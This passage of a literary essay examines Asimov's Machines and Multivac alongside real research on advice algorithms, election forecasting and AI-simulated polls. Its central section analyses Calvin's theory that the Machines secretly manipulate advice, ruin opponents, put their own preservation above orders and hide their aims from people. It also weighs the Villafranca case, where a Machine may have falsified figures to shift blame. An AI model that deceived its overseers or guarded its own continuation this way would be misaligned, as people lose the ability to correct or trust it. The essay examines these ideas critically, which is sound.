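Suppose a steel manager always makes 10 per cent more than the Machine advises. When the Machine first recommends 1,000 tons, the manager makes 1,100. After detecting this pattern, the Machine divides its target by 1.1 and recommends 909 tons, so the manager's usual extra 10 per cent brings output to 1,000. For a manager who always makes 20 per cent less than advised, the Machine would divide by 0.8 and recommend 1,250 tons.

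If the correction works this well, the directors of World Steel could not have caused a surplus by defiance, and the Machine must have wanted one. It could have got one without lying. Knowing the manager's habit, it could ask for 1,000 tons, as it would ask anyone else, and let the extra 100 tons discredit the manager. Asimov doesn't say that this happened at World Steel. It is the mildest form Calvin's theory can take, because the directors would suffer only from their own disobedience.

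In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) study the same problem in real advice systems. They model a person who sometimes follows an algorithm's recommendations and otherwise falls back on habit. They argue that the algorithm should account for this when choosing its advice, since advice that assumes the person always obeys can be worse than no advice.

In one example, the algorithm recommends an unfamiliar option, such as a new medical treatment, that is slightly better than the usual one only if the person also follows the advice at the next step. With one choice of numbers, habit alone scores 0.50 and perfect obedience scores 0.55. Somebody who follows the advice half the time scores only about 0.28, because they often begin the new treatment and then continue it in the old way. The advice does more harm than good unless they follow it more than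 95 per cent of the time. A planner that ignored disobedience could do similar damage in Susan Calvin's world, so Calvin has good reason to expect the Machines to allow for it.

*A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) is even closer to what she describes. Its algorithm learns how often a person follows its advice and adjusts the advice accordingly. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite earlier research at the online retailer Alibaba, where an algorithm recommends which box warehouse workers should use for each order. When researchers changed the recommendations they expected workers to overrule more often than not, packing time fell by 4.5 per cent.

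In the same warehouses, workers sometimes chose a smaller box than the algorithm recommended because they could see that the goods would fold or squash, which the algorithm didn't take into account. Calvin treats disobedience as a bias to cancel, but here it also carried information that the planner lacked. A Machine that merely cancelled it would recommend an even larger box, and the worker would then choose the size originally recommended, which was too big.

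### Where the correction fails

The arithmetic works only if people are consistent. A manager might make 30 per cent too much in half the months and 10 per cent too little in the rest. The average excess is still 10 per cent, so the Machine sets the figure at 909 tons. It gets 1,182 tons in some months and 818 in others. The yearly total is right, but factories that need 1,000 tons every month run short in half of them. The Machine also could not predict that someone who had obeyed for ten years would disobey once, since nothing in that person's record would point to it.

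A manager who knows about the correction can defeat it. If the Machine advises 909 tons, the manager works out that its true target is 1,000 and makes 1,100. The Machine then calculates a 21 per cent excess and advises 826 tons next time. The manager repeats the calculation and makes 1,100 again, and can keep doing so however low the advice goes.

The economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, discuss a similar regress in public forecasting. If a forecaster adjusts a forecast to allow for people's reaction to it, people react to the adjusted forecast, and that one fails too. In 1954 the two economists had shown that this regress does not make correct public forecasts of social events impossible, although some scholars had concluded that it did. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that a correct public forecast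 exists as long as the quantities stay within limits and people's reactions change without sudden jumps.

For example, suppose that steel mills produce more when the Machine forecasts a high price, so that the actual price is always 150 minus half the forecast. A forecast of 120 leads to a price of 90, and a forecast of 90 leads to a price of 105, but a forecast of 100 leads to a price of 100. A forecaster who knows how the mills react can solve for this number without making wrong forecasts first.

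To find that number, the forecaster has to know how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera considers this so demanding that forecasters might never find a correct forecast even where one exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. This is a problem for the Machines, whose great strength is that they use all available data.

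The Machines must also get the output they need, which is harder than forecasting it. A Machine could correctly predict that the defiant manager will make 1,100 tons when it needs 1,000. It can get 1,000 only if the manager doesn't know the real target. Correcting for defiance therefore gives the Machines a practical reason for secrecy, separate from the one Calvin offers.

Szegeczowska suspects that Consolidated Cinnabar never asks the Machine for advice. If she is right, the Machine cannot influence the firm by adjusting its advice, and would have to act through others, for instance by telling other mines to produce more mercury. Vrasayana's bankruptcy shows that such indirect action can ruin a business. The Machine did not need him to follow any instruction, because approving a better plant nearby was enough. The Machines cannot enforce any single order, as Byerley complains, but as long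 as most firms obey, they can change the conditions under which a disobedient one does business. This is why Calvin calls control of the economy the greatest of weapons.

### From protecting humanity to keeping a secret

To explain why robots bound by the First Law would harm anyone on purpose, Calvin argues that the Machines work for all humanity and not for any single person, so the law takes a new form for them: a Machine may not harm humanity, or let it come to harm by failing to act. In the 1950 story this is only Calvin's inference, since nobody built that version of the law into the Machines and no Machine has confirmed it. Asimov made a law of this kind explicit 35 years later, as the Zeroth Law.

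Calvin draws the rest of the argument out of Byerley by questioning him. He agrees that economic dislocation harms humanity most, and says "unwillingly" that its most likely cause would be the destruction of the Machines. The Machines must therefore protect themselves for humanity's sake. By this reasoning, self-preservation, the lowest of the Three Laws, becomes part of the highest, so orders no longer override it.

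The same law limits what they may do to opponents. Calvin says that a Machine cannot harm a person more than minimally, and then only to save a greater number. Vrasayana's case fits this well, since he still earns a living, his workers soon found other jobs, and the old plant is in use.

However, "minimally" can only mean as little as the purpose requires, and the stakes here are enormous. Suppose one opponent raised the chance of a collapse by one in a million, and the collapse would kill a tenth of the Earth's 3.3 billion people. The expected loss would be 330 lives. If the Machines could prevent it only by killing the opponent, the same reasoning would lead them to kill. The members of the Society are safe from being killed because demoting them is enough.

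Calvin ends by explaining why the Machines keep their actions secret. When asked about the surplus steel, the Machine had replied that the matter "admits of no explanation". Calvin takes this to mean that the Machine would not give an explanation, rather than that none existed or that it could not find one. She thinks it refused because the knowledge itself would do harm. If people learned that the Machines were directing their future as well as answering their questions, this might hurt their pride and make them unhappy.

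Calvin had met this behaviour before in "Liar!", where a mind-reading robot called Herbie tells people whatever they want to hear because it counts hurt feelings as harm under the First Law. It tells Calvin that the colleague she loves is in love with her. When she learns that he is about to marry someone else, she traps Herbie in a question that it can neither answer nor refuse without hurting somebody, and its mind collapses. Her verdict on Herbie, "Liar!", is the last word of the story, but some thirty years later she defends machines that hide the truth for the same reason. Unlike what Herbie told people, the Machine's reply to Byerley is not exactly a lie, but it keeps people just as ignorant.

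Calvin's confidence is also odd because, at the start of the evening, she tells Byerley that the Machines have no personality and very limited functions. She says the Laws have so little room to interact in them that her one method is "virtually useless". By the end she is using that method to explain their motives, their tact about human pride and their plans for civilization. In between, she does not learn that the Machines are less limited than she had thought.

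### Villafranca's complaint

Villafranca's case is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that the Machines do minimal harm. After the cave-in, officials ran his original data and assumptions through the Machine and got different results from those he had used. His figures did not account for the effect of heavy rain on the shape of the cutting. Villafranca protested that the Machine had given him a different answer the first time and that he had followed it faithfully. Ngoma laughs this off because he thinks Villafranca would be unlikely to blame himself.

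If Calvin is right, Villafranca was probably telling the truth and had obeyed the Machine, so its correction for disobedience cannot explain what happened to him. The Machine would have had to give him unsafe figures for a major excavation and then give the investigators safe ones, so that he took the blame. This is much more serious than refusing to explain a decision. Nobody died, as far as Ngoma remembers, but to be sure that nobody would, the Machine would have had to know where every labourer would be standing when the ground gave way. By Ngoma's account, it could not even predict exactly how many labourers the canal would have.

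Villafranca may instead have been lying, or may have entered something wrongly the first time. In that case he lost his post for a serious mistake of his own, and Calvin has one fewer example of the Machines removing an opponent. The example supports her only if the Machines deceived an obedient man and risked his workers' lives, but she mentions his demotion and not the cave-in.

The inquiry is weak because officials tested Villafranca's story about the Machine by asking the same Machine. If the Machine can change an answer to remove an opponent, a second run can't show what it answered the first time. A printed copy of the original answer would have settled the dispute, but nobody in the story looks for one.

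### A guess that is hard to refute

Byerley objects twice that Calvin doesn't know any of this. She admits that she is guessing, but says he had better rely on a guess based on a lifetime's experience with robots. The Machines' secrecy makes her guess hard to disprove. If a Machine denied the scheme, Calvin could say that it was sparing people's feelings, and its refusal to explain already counts in her favour. She tells Byerley that people can only "keep on guessing".

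Byerley could test Calvin's claim by comparing how often mishaps strike members of the Society and comparable people outside it. If members suffer more, he could check whether those who follow the Machines' advice suffer as much as those who ignore it. Equal suffering would support Calvin. If only those who ignored the advice did badly, a much simpler explanation would be that members distrust good advice and suffer for it. That would not explain Vrasayana's case, since he had no warning to ignore. Byerley has investigators who could do this work, and they are already examining the books of Consolidated Cinnabar. Calvin's prediction about the ban is a weaker test, because a law aimed at some of the most powerful men on Earth would run into trouble even if the Machines did not interfere.

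Calvin's explanation of the secrecy also has to account for her revealing the secret. She tells Byerley, and in *I, Robot* she tells a reporter whose news service can reach three billion people. If the knowledge harms humanity, the Machines should have stopped her, or at least kept Byerley from consulting her. They may have judged that nobody would believe an old woman's guess, but then people can hear the truth with little harm, and the Machines have less reason to hide it.

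The step about self-preservation has a more serious problem, because the Machines both judge how much harm their loss would cause and draw up the plans that determine how much people depend on them. In their first year, losing them would have sent the East back to an economy it still knew how to run. Ten years later, its yeast industry has grown so large and complicated that losing the Machine could cause famine. A Machine could reduce this danger by training people to plan without it, or by keeping a simpler system in reserve. Calvin considers only removing the people who might do away with the Machines. Ngoma still believes that the Tropics could manage alone, so whether the Machines are indispensable is at least debatable.

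### The closing exchange

Byerley sees that if Calvin is right, then so is the Society for Humanity, and mankind has lost its say in its own future. "It never had any, really," Calvin replies. She says that people were always at the mercy of economic and social forces they did not understand, of the weather and of the fortunes of war, and that the Machines do understand these forces. Byerley calls this horrible, and Calvin answers, "Perhaps how wonderful!"

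There are good arguments for Calvin's side. The wars that Byerley fears would be fought with atomic weapons, and the Machines appear to have prevented them while harming only a few careers. His plan would punish every member of the Society and impose a political test on every engineer. Szegeczowska, whose region has lost most of its importance, still finds peace pleasant "after seven thousand years of war". People who would otherwise starve or die in battle have a strong reason to prefer a secret planner to an open struggle. Reger takes Calvin's enthusiasm as an early sign of Asimov's own belief in systems that make people co-operate even against their inclinations.

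Byerley's ban would at least be public. Members would know what they had lost and why, they could argue against the law, and a later Congress could repeal it. Vrasayana believes he lost to a better factory and doesn't know he was punished, so he can't appeal or ask for mercy.

Calvin's claim about the past is also too strong. In Byerley's history of Europe's wars, revolutionaries and colonial peoples threw off their rulers. They had some say in their future, though they did not control it, and so did the people who built the Machines.

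Even if people had been as helpless as she says, living under a hidden ruler would differ from living through a drought, because people can have reason to resent a ruler but not the weather. Political philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) define freedom as not being under anyone's arbitrary power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism associates the modern version with Quentin Skinner and Philip Pettit. On this view, a servant with a kind master is still unfree, because the servant's comfort depends on the master's continued goodwill. The encyclopedia's entry on domination adds that people under such power typically have cause for resentment.

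The Machines, as Calvin describes them, watch for resistance and act against it, so people cannot gradually learn to protect themselves as they did against floods and disease. Calvin might answer that a Machine without personality has no will, and is therefore more like the weather than a master, but the weather does not act against people who resist it. People lose something under the Machines, but that loss may not outweigh an end to war and famine, and someone who had lived through either might reasonably accept it.

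That bargain is harder to accept because Calvin does not know where the Machines are taking people. She says humanity might be happiest in a simple farming society with fewer people, in cities, under a strict caste system, or in anarchy. Whichever it is, she says, the Machines will move towards it, "preferably without telling us", because people would fight the change. Calvin is now defending a system that might abolish industry or sort people into castes, although the public agreed only to the one Byerley described at the start of the evening, which matched supply to demand.

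Byerley begins by showing that wars everyone called inevitable turned out not to be. Calvin ends by telling him that all conflicts are now "evitable" and only the Machines are inevitable, and he has no answer.

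## How Multivac decides an election by questioning one voter

The Machines direct the economy but leave politicians such as Byerley in office. In "Franchise" (*If*, August 1955), Multivac fills every elected post in the United States after questioning one citizen, who receives the title Voter of the Year. Asimov sets the story in 2008, when the Voter is Norman Muller, a clerk in a small department store in Bloomington, Indiana, who is usually content with his job, wife and daughter.

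### How Multivac chooses and questions the Voter

Elections take place every year, and the government announces the Voter's name only the day before. Until then, commentators guess at the state and county, and politicians make speeches wherever they think Multivac will pick the Voter. Muller's wife Sarah, who would love him to be the Voter, points out that his odds are better than one in 200 million, the country's population, because the Voter is always a man between twenty and sixty. That leaves about 50 million candidates. Muller works out that if the Voter comes from Indiana, as commentators predict, there are one and a quarter million.

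Nobody explains why the chosen voter is always a man. The system goes back at least to 1988, and if Multivac were equally likely to pick a woman, the chance of twenty men in a row would be about one in a million. Either a rule excludes women or Multivac's analysis rates them as unrepresentative, and the Mullers mention neither possibility.

Phil Handley, a Secret Service agent, brings Muller the news and explains the choice. Multivac weighs billions of known factors but lacks one, "the reaction pattern of the human mind". Americans constantly influence one another, so Multivac can examine any one person's mind and use it to estimate everyone else's. Some people suit this purpose better than others, depending on the year's events. Handley tells Muller that he isn't the smartest or the luckiest American, "just the most representative". He also admits that Multivac makes mistakes. In 1993 it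 picked a man who died of a stroke two hours before agents were due to notify him. The government keeps substitutes ready for such cases.

Agents then confine Muller to his house. They keep out newspapers and disconnect the television so that nothing sways him, and on election day they drive him to a hospital in an armoured car. There he meets John Paulson, the Senior Computer, a title that uses "computer" in the old sense of a person who calculates. Multivac is underground at a secret location and is linked to the hospital by radio beam. Paulson says Multivac already has most of what it needs to decide every national, state and local election, and only has to check "certain imponderable attitudes of mind".

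The questions arrive as patterns of holes in metal foil, which another machine turns into words. They may be about rubbish collection, or whether Muller has his own doctor. He answers at any length he likes, then listens to a recording and corrects it before the technicians send it on. Meanwhile, instruments record his blood pressure, heartbeat, brain waves and skin conductivity. Paulson explains that these readings are used to judge how strongly Muller feels, not to detect lies, and says Multivac "will understand your feelings better than you yourself." If Muller calls his daughter's school overcrowded, for example, the readings show how much he cares about it, which his words alone don't.

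The session lasts nearly three hours, and the only question Muller can remember afterwards is what he thinks of the price of eggs. He waits another hour while Multivac combines his answers with trillions of other items and settles thousands of contests, down to a council seat in Wilkesboro, North Carolina. Multivac may ask him another question or two if a contest is too close, but this time it doesn't need to. As far as the reader learns, nobody has asked Muller which candidate he prefers, and Paulson refuses to tell him who has won.

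### Fear, ambition and pride

Muller is terrified when he learns he is the Voter. He remembers Humphrey MacComber, a farmer who was the Voter in 1988, when Ridgely became president. Ridgely had appealed to people with empty promises and "racist baloney", as Muller puts it, but Americans still blame "the goddam MacComber vote". Muller has used the phrase himself. Now he thinks MacComber was a poor man who never asked for the job, and he tells Sarah he will refuse or pretend to be ill.

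Sarah answers that the responsibility is Multivac's, and that everyone knows it. She is thinking about fame, a branch manager's post and a decent pension, and she wins the argument by reminding him what he owes their daughter. Linda, who is ten, sulks because she can't leave the house, but on election morning she enjoys seeing the police cars. Sarah's father, Matthew Hortenweiler, is old enough to have voted in an ordinary election and thinks the arrangement is foolish. When he tells Linda that he once voted, Sarah hurries to explain it away, in case the neighbours hear.

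The officials are kind to Muller but give him no choice. Handley asks the family to call him Phil. He has broken the news to six Voters and has never seen the "holy, dedicated look" that actors playing Voters have on television. Paulson smiles and offers a cigarette, but when Muller says he won't answer any more questions, Paulson tells him that he must.

Muller's fear turns to pride only when the questioning is over. In the story's last sentence, he reflects that the citizens of the "first and greatest Electronic Democracy" have, through him, "exercised once again its free, untrammeled franchise". Asimov gives him the language of a patriotic speech, and Muller believes it, though little of it is true. Armed men have kept him at home, he could not refuse, no other citizen has done anything, and he doesn't know whom the country has chosen.

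### UNIVAC on election night

Matthew tells Linda that the system began because people were too impatient to wait all night for the count. Engineers built machines that predicted the result by comparing the first few votes with earlier results from the same places. Bigger machines needed fewer votes, until Multivac needed only one.

The first part of this history had really happened three years before the story appeared. On 4 November 1952, the same day of the year as Muller's election, the television network CBS used a UNIVAC, the computer whose name Asimov had misunderstood, to forecast the presidential election between the Republican Dwight Eisenhower and the Democrat Adlai Stevenson. According to IEEE-USA InSight, an engineers' magazine, the program measured how far the early returns differed from what past elections suggested, then applied that difference to places that had not yet reported.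 For example, if towns that usually gave the Republicans 45 per cent were now giving them 52, it would add about seven points to the Republican share expected in similar towns.

*Battle of the Brains* (Chinoy, 2010), a dissertation based on recordings of the broadcast and company papers, gives the fullest account of election night. The first forecast used 3,398,745 votes and gave Eisenhower 43 of the 48 states, with odds of 100 to 1 in his favour. The printout showed "00 to 1" because the programmers had not left room for a third digit. According to *Have you got a prediction for us, UNIVAC?* (Bochannek, 2012), about 61 million people voted for the two main candidates, so the forecast used between 5 and 6 per cent of their votes. MIT Technology Review's *Picking the President* (2004) gives 1 per cent, which is too low.

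CBS viewers did not see that forecast. They saw three others, each quite different from the last.

| Time | Electoral votes, Eisenhower to Stevenson | Odds on Eisenhower | Did CBS broadcast it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably about 9:15 p.m. | 438 to 93 | 100 to 1 | No |
| About 10:30 p.m. | 314 to 217 | 3 to 1 or 4 to 1, depending on the announcer | Yes |
| About 11:30 p.m. | 270 to 261 | 8 to 7 | Yes |
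| Shortly before midnight | 424 to 107 | 100 to 1 or more | Yes |
| Actual result | 442 to 89 | | |

Most retellings put the first forecast at 8:30, but Chinoy points out that CBS had only about 1.2 million votes then and did not pass three million until shortly before 9:15.

The team from Remington Rand, UNIVAC's manufacturer, did not believe the first forecast. Polls had suggested a close race, and journalists and pollsters were still embarrassed about wrongly expecting Harry Truman to lose in 1948. One member later admitted that some of them had trusted the Gallup Poll more than the computer. The team looked for a programming error, found none, and then weakened the part of the program that extended the swing to places without returns. Just before 12:30 a.m., Arthur Draper of Remington Rand explained this on the air. "It was right, we were wrong," he said. "Next year we'll believe it."

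According to the participants, the team in Philadelphia, where the computer was, decided to hold back the first forecast, though people often attribute the hesitation to the network. Chinoy found no clear evidence that anyone at CBS knew of that forecast. In an interview for the University of Maryland's *The dawn of election night computer forecasting*, he called the usual tale of a wise machine and foolish people "cartoon-like". The *Hartford Courant* had called Connecticut for Eisenhower at 7:40, and at 8:35 the opinion analyst Samuel Lubell predicted on CBS radio that Eisenhower would "crack the South". UNIVAC had the wrong figures for Massachusetts all night and still gave the state to Stevenson after three local newspapers had called it for Eisenhower.

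UNIVAC's first forecast was also less accurate than the electoral votes suggest. It missed those by only four, but it predicted about 33 million popular votes for Eisenhower and 19 million for Stevenson, who received 27.3 million. That gave Eisenhower about 63 per cent of the two-candidate vote, when he won 55. This error hardly affected the electoral votes, since a state counts the same whether a candidate wins it by ten points or twenty-five.

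In the next presidential election, in 1956, ABC set the pollster Lou Harris against a computer, according to WRVO's *The Night A Computer Predicted The Next President* (2012). Harris chose districts that he expected to mirror the whole country and worked out their results with slide rules, and his team won. This is a closer parallel to Norman Muller, because Multivac's search for the most representative American applies the same idea to one person.

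### What one voter can add to a forecast

When opinion is divided about equally, a poll of *n* randomly chosen voters has a standard error, or typical distance from the truth, of about 50/√*n* percentage points. That is 1.6 points for 1,000 voters and 5 for 100. A single voter can only put a candidate's support at 0 or 100 per cent, so the error is 50 points and Muller is no use as a sample of the electorate.

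Having many votes does not guarantee accuracy either. A random sample as large as UNIVAC's 3.4 million votes would have a standard error of less than 0.03 percentage points. UNIVAC missed Eisenhower's share by eight points, about 300 times as much. Early returns are not a random sample. The program had to assume that the rest of the country would move the same way, and its accuracy depended mostly on that assumption.

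Muller could still supply the last reading for a model that knows nearly everything else, which is roughly how Paulson describes his job. Suppose the only thing Multivac doesn't know is the national swing, a change of mood that moves every district by the same amount. From its records it can estimate this swing with a standard deviation of 2 points, so it is within 2 points about two-thirds of the time. Muller's interview then provides a separate estimate with an error of 1 point. The best way to combine them is to weight each by one over the square of its error, so that the interview counts four times as much as the records. The remaining uncertainty is

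1/√(1/2² + 1/1²) ≈ 0.9 points.

If the records point to a tie and the interview puts one candidate at 52 per cent, the combined estimate is 51.6 per cent. There is then about a 96 per cent chance that this candidate is actually ahead, which would be a useful gain in certainty from three hours of questions.

The assumption that the interview has an error of 1 point is weak. Muller's mood partly reflects the nation's, but he has also slept for only an hour, is frightened, and had a hard day at the store a few weeks ago. More sensitive instruments would measure his feelings more exactly, but they would not show which of them he shares with other Americans. If one person's likelihood of supporting a party typically moves 10 points more or less than the nation's, his interview has an error of at least 10 points, and the uncertainty falls only from 2 points to 1.96. Averaging the results from 100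 people like him would reduce the error to 1 point, but nobody in the story explains why Multivac questions only one person.

Handley would probably reply that Multivac picks the person with the fewest peculiarities, but Multivac can judge this only from old data, and the interview is supposed to reveal something those data don't contain. Being selected also makes Muller unusual, since no other American has just spent three days under guard, worrying that the country will curse his name. The officials evidently see the problem, since they give him time to get used to his position and want him to face Multivac in "as normal a state of mind as possible".

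A national swing wouldn't settle local contests. The council seat in Wilkesboro may depend on a road or a scandal that Muller has never heard of. If Multivac decided 5,000 contests and got 99 per cent of them right, 50 people would take office against the voters' wishes, and there would be no vote count to show which 50.

UNIVAC's programmers could compare their forecast with the real result within days, and they could rely on past elections in which people had actually voted. In the story, the United States stopped holding such elections about forty years earlier. The results since then are Multivac's own conclusions, so nobody can use them to check whether it predicts votes correctly. An early mistake about how farmers vote, for example, could pass from one election to the next without anybody noticing.

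### Voters who exist only in a computer

The pollster G. Elliott Morris begins *AI can't replace polling* (2025) with a summary of "Franchise" and compares Multivac with companies that use language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, in place of survey respondents. The companies give the model a profile, such as a college-educated white voter in Utah, ask how that person would answer, and repeat this thousands of times. *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (2023) traces the general idea to about 1961, a few years after the story, when the Simulmatics Corporation pooled old surveys to simulate elections under different conditions.

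Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* argues that a poll collects new information about what people think, while a simulation only processes what the model already has. By that standard, Multivac is slightly better than an AI poll because it questions one real person.

Morris later tested the method with two colleagues at Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the answer. For *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026), they took 1,000 profiles from census records and estimated each person's political views from about 15,000 real interviews. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 give the probability of each possible answer to 16 questions. The results differed from real surveys by 6.6 points on average. The error was only 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress and 2.1 on approval of President Trump, about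 as accurate as an ordinary poll. It was 12.8 points on how much people had heard about an American strike in Venezuela, which took place after the model was trained.

Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. As with UNIVAC, the problem was the model, and adding more cases could not fix it. Errors within the parties were larger, at 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. The model made both groups too moderate, so the errors partly cancelled out in the national averages. Newer models may do better, though switching models made little difference in these tests.

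South Korean elections give a harder test, because the simulated votes can be compared with real ones. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) reports a simulation of voters based on census data. For the 2022 presidential election, the simulation came within 2.1 points on average. That is impressive for a forecast, but the real margin was 0.73 points, so it would be a poor way to choose the president. For 2017, the simulation gave the winner, Moon Jae-in, 71.3 per cent of the vote, when he received 41.1. It gave a third candidate, Ahn Cheol-soo, 0.9 per cent, when more than a fifth of voters had supported him.

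Matthew raises a similar possibility when he complains about Multivac: "Maybe I want to vote cockeyed just for the pleasure of it." A model can allow for a few such people, but in 2017 a fifth of the Korean electorate did something that was almost impossible in the simulation. If the simulation had decided the election, Ahn's supporters could not have shown that they existed.

### Satire or extrapolation

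Many readers take "Franchise" as an extrapolation from 1952. In *The Robots Are Here*, a 2013 *Politico* essay available online from the Mercatus Center, the economist Tyler Cowen called the story "stunningly prescient". He compared it to campaigns that use computers to analyze data about voters and influence them, and to forecasters who predict most results before anyone votes. The comparison to forecasters fits the story well, but the one to campaigns fits less well because Asimov's politicians don't know whom to influence. Matthew recalls that Multivac was supposed to end campaigning, but says there is more of it than ever, "only now they do it blind".

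The website Asimov Reviews also reads "Franchise" as extrapolation, and as an example of Asimov's paternalism. On this view, a properly programmed computer can take better care of people's future than they can, as in "The Evitable Conflict". But Multivac's task in "Franchise" is to find out what voters want, and nobody in the story claims that it improves on their wishes. If Muller is right about Ridgely, Multivac gave the country a president who had appealed to racism, because that was what the country would have chosen. The Machines, at least as Calvin describes them, would have tried to prevent such a result.

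The law professor Daniel Solove, writing on the blog of his company TeachPrivacy in 2026, reads the story as satire. He thinks it ridicules people's faith in prediction, and he relates it to the algorithms that now help to decide who gets a job, a loan or a prison sentence. He and Hideyuki Matsumi have argued that such predictions "are used not to see the future but to shape it". This is true of Multivac, whose forecast puts the winner in office and so can never turn out wrong. But Solove goes too far when he says that the characters blindly accept Multivac as infallible. Handley volunteers an example of its mistakes, Muller asks twice whether it could be wrong, and Matthew keeps objecting throughout. They go along with Multivac anyway, for money, from habit or because an agent is in the living room.

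The Forward's *How sci-fi visionary Isaac Asimov foresaw the madness of our forthcoming election*, an essay from the weeks before the 2024 election, puts more of the blame on the public. Its writer had been impressed by the computer as a teenager, but noticed on rereading "Franchise" that Americans had let this happen. The story supports that view, since Matthew describes people who were tired of waiting for results and mentions no coup or crisis.

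The satirical reading explains more of the story. A straightforward extrapolation would not need Sarah's plans for a pension, the curse on MacComber or a last sentence that obviously contradicts the facts. But Asimov gives the satire no villain, and even Matthew complains about being deprived of a vote, not about being badly governed.

### What voting is for if the forecast is right

In *For Investors Trying to Price Risk, AI Polling Is Long Overdue* (RealClearMarkets, 2026), the risk manager Aaron Brown argues that Multivac would preserve what matters about an election if it really named the people voters would have chosen. He reads Multivac as an attempt to find the people's real will without the bribery, exclusion and error of actual elections. He writes that a simulation that models each person and adds up the results draws on the same source of legitimacy as an election. He calls this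 "synthetic democratic legitimacy" and recommends it mainly for countries without free elections, where a rough estimate of public opinion is better than none.

Brown's argument is strongest where he applies it himself, in Belarus. An estimate of what Belarusians want could show outsiders something that an official result conceals. But it would not remove anyone from office, and a government that used one instead of an election would be asking people to trust its own account of what they want.

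Even a correct forecast would preserve only some of what voting does. It would secure choice in one sense, since the preferred candidate would take office. It would also keep politicians accountable up to a point, because Multivac would remove an unpopular president just as voters would. It is less clear that it would preserve consent. People who vote take part in a procedure and so give the winner some claim on them, even if their candidate loses. In Muller's America, one man takes part, under guard, and the others learn the result. Matthew admits that his own vote may not have counted for much, but says "it was as good as anyone else's", an equality that is lost when only Muller is questioned.

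The public also escapes responsibility. After an ordinary election, Ridgely's voters would know they had helped to elect him, even though the ballot was secret. Under Multivac they can blame MacComber, while Sarah can say the responsibility is Multivac's. MacComber did have some power. If an interview counts four times as much as the records, as in the example above, a toothache that shifted the reading by one point would shift the forecast by 0.8 points and could decide a close election. But he could not use that power deliberately, because he had no idea how Multivac would interpret his answers.

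Voters also lose the chance to change their minds. This need not make the result less accurate, because a good forecast can allow for the usual number of last-minute changes. But people who dislike an ordinary forecast can still vote against it, and they can't do that with Multivac's forecast, which decides the election.

After several decades, it may not be clear what Multivac is forecasting. It is supposed to work out how Americans would have voted, but people who don't expect to vote have less reason to compare the candidates and argue about them, so they may never form the opinions that Multivac is meant to detect. In the month before Handley arrives, the Mullers talk about which state Multivac will pick, whether the president will speak in Indianapolis and what a Voter can earn, but none of them ever says who ought to win.

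## How Multivac forecasts crime and answers private questions

In "Franchise", Multivac questions one American and works out from his answers how the rest of the country would vote. In "All the Troubles of the World" (*Super-Science Fiction*, April 1958), it has a file on everyone on Earth. The computer has been growing for fifty years, and its lines run from Washington, D.C., into every city and town. It directs the world economy, but the public judges it mainly by how well it prevents crime. It also answers any question people type into it, however private.

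### Four billion files

Every day Multivac projects its four billion sets of facts about individual people one day into the future. Local Corrections Departments, the police of the story, receive lists of the crimes likely in their areas. The Central Board of Corrections in Washington gets the complete list, a stack of paper about six inches thick that no human could read in full.

The most intimate facts come from the people themselves. Parents fill in a form every year about each child's schooling, illnesses and habits. At eighteen, young people take over this duty. After several days of physical and neurological examinations, they are sworn in at a public ceremony in a stadium and write down their innermost thoughts and most secret deeds. Randolph Hoch, who runs the ceremony in Baltimore, admits that the first confession is embarrassing. He says that in return, Multivac will know if they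 are in danger from an accident or another person, and that if they plan to harm somebody, officials will stop them early enough to make punishment unnecessary.

Hoch warns them not to lie, because one false answer will not fit with the others and a complete set of false answers will form a distorted pattern that Multivac can recognize. Like Mackenzie's test of the 57-degree July, this method can miss false information that is consistent. A man who wrongly believes that he has forgiven his brother may give answers that all agree. The neurological examination might reveal the grudge, but Hoch mentions the examination only as part of the ceremony at eighteen, while people fill out the forms every year.

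He also promises that only Multivac will know their answers, unless authorized officials decide the answers are needed to protect somebody. Later in the story, Corrections officers ask the Baltimore station for a boy's private question and the answer he received, and send both to headquarters at once.

### A booth in exchange for privacy

Harold Quimby, who handles complaints at that station, describes the arrangement as a bargain. He says Multivac is essentially an invader of privacy and people no longer have anywhere to hide a thought. In return they received peace, prosperity and safety, but he thinks those benefits are too abstract and that everyone needed a personal reward as well. So everyone lives within reach of a Multivac station. Visitors hand in a form, type a question in a booth, and receive a card with the answer within minutes.

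About five million of Multivac's circuits may be answering questions at any moment. If each question takes five minutes, Multivac answers 1.4 billion a day, or roughly one for every three people. Multivac has a quadrillion circuits or more, so this service uses at most one in 200 million of them. The service also gives people a reason to be grateful to a computer that watches them.

Answering private questions also gives Multivac more information, because it files each question and answer with the other facts about the person who asked. A woman who asks whether to leave her husband gets advice, but Multivac will also use her question to forecast her behaviour and perhaps his. Quimby considers this a further benefit, since even a silly or impertinent question helps Multivac to understand humanity. But the answers are supposed to compensate people for their lost privacy, and asking for them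 means giving up more of it.

Calling this exchange a bargain makes it sound more voluntary than it is. People choose whether to visit a booth, but Hoch tells the eighteen-year-olds that they must fill in the forms, and nobody mentions a way to refuse. Still, the people in Quimby's queue seem to value the service. Their faces show fear and even anguish, but also hope, which grows as they get nearer to the booths. Someone with a painful problem and nobody to consult might well accept the exchange even if they were free to refuse it.

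### The morning list

Bernard Gulliman, an elected politician, is in the fourth week of a one-year term as Chairman of the Central Board. One morning he finds two first-degree murders on the list, more than he has yet seen in a day. Neither has a probability above 15 per cent. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one will happen is no more than

1 − 0.85² ≈ 28 per cent.

Ali Othman, the permanent official who runs the Board's daily work, has already put the likely killers and victims under observation, and the probabilities are falling.

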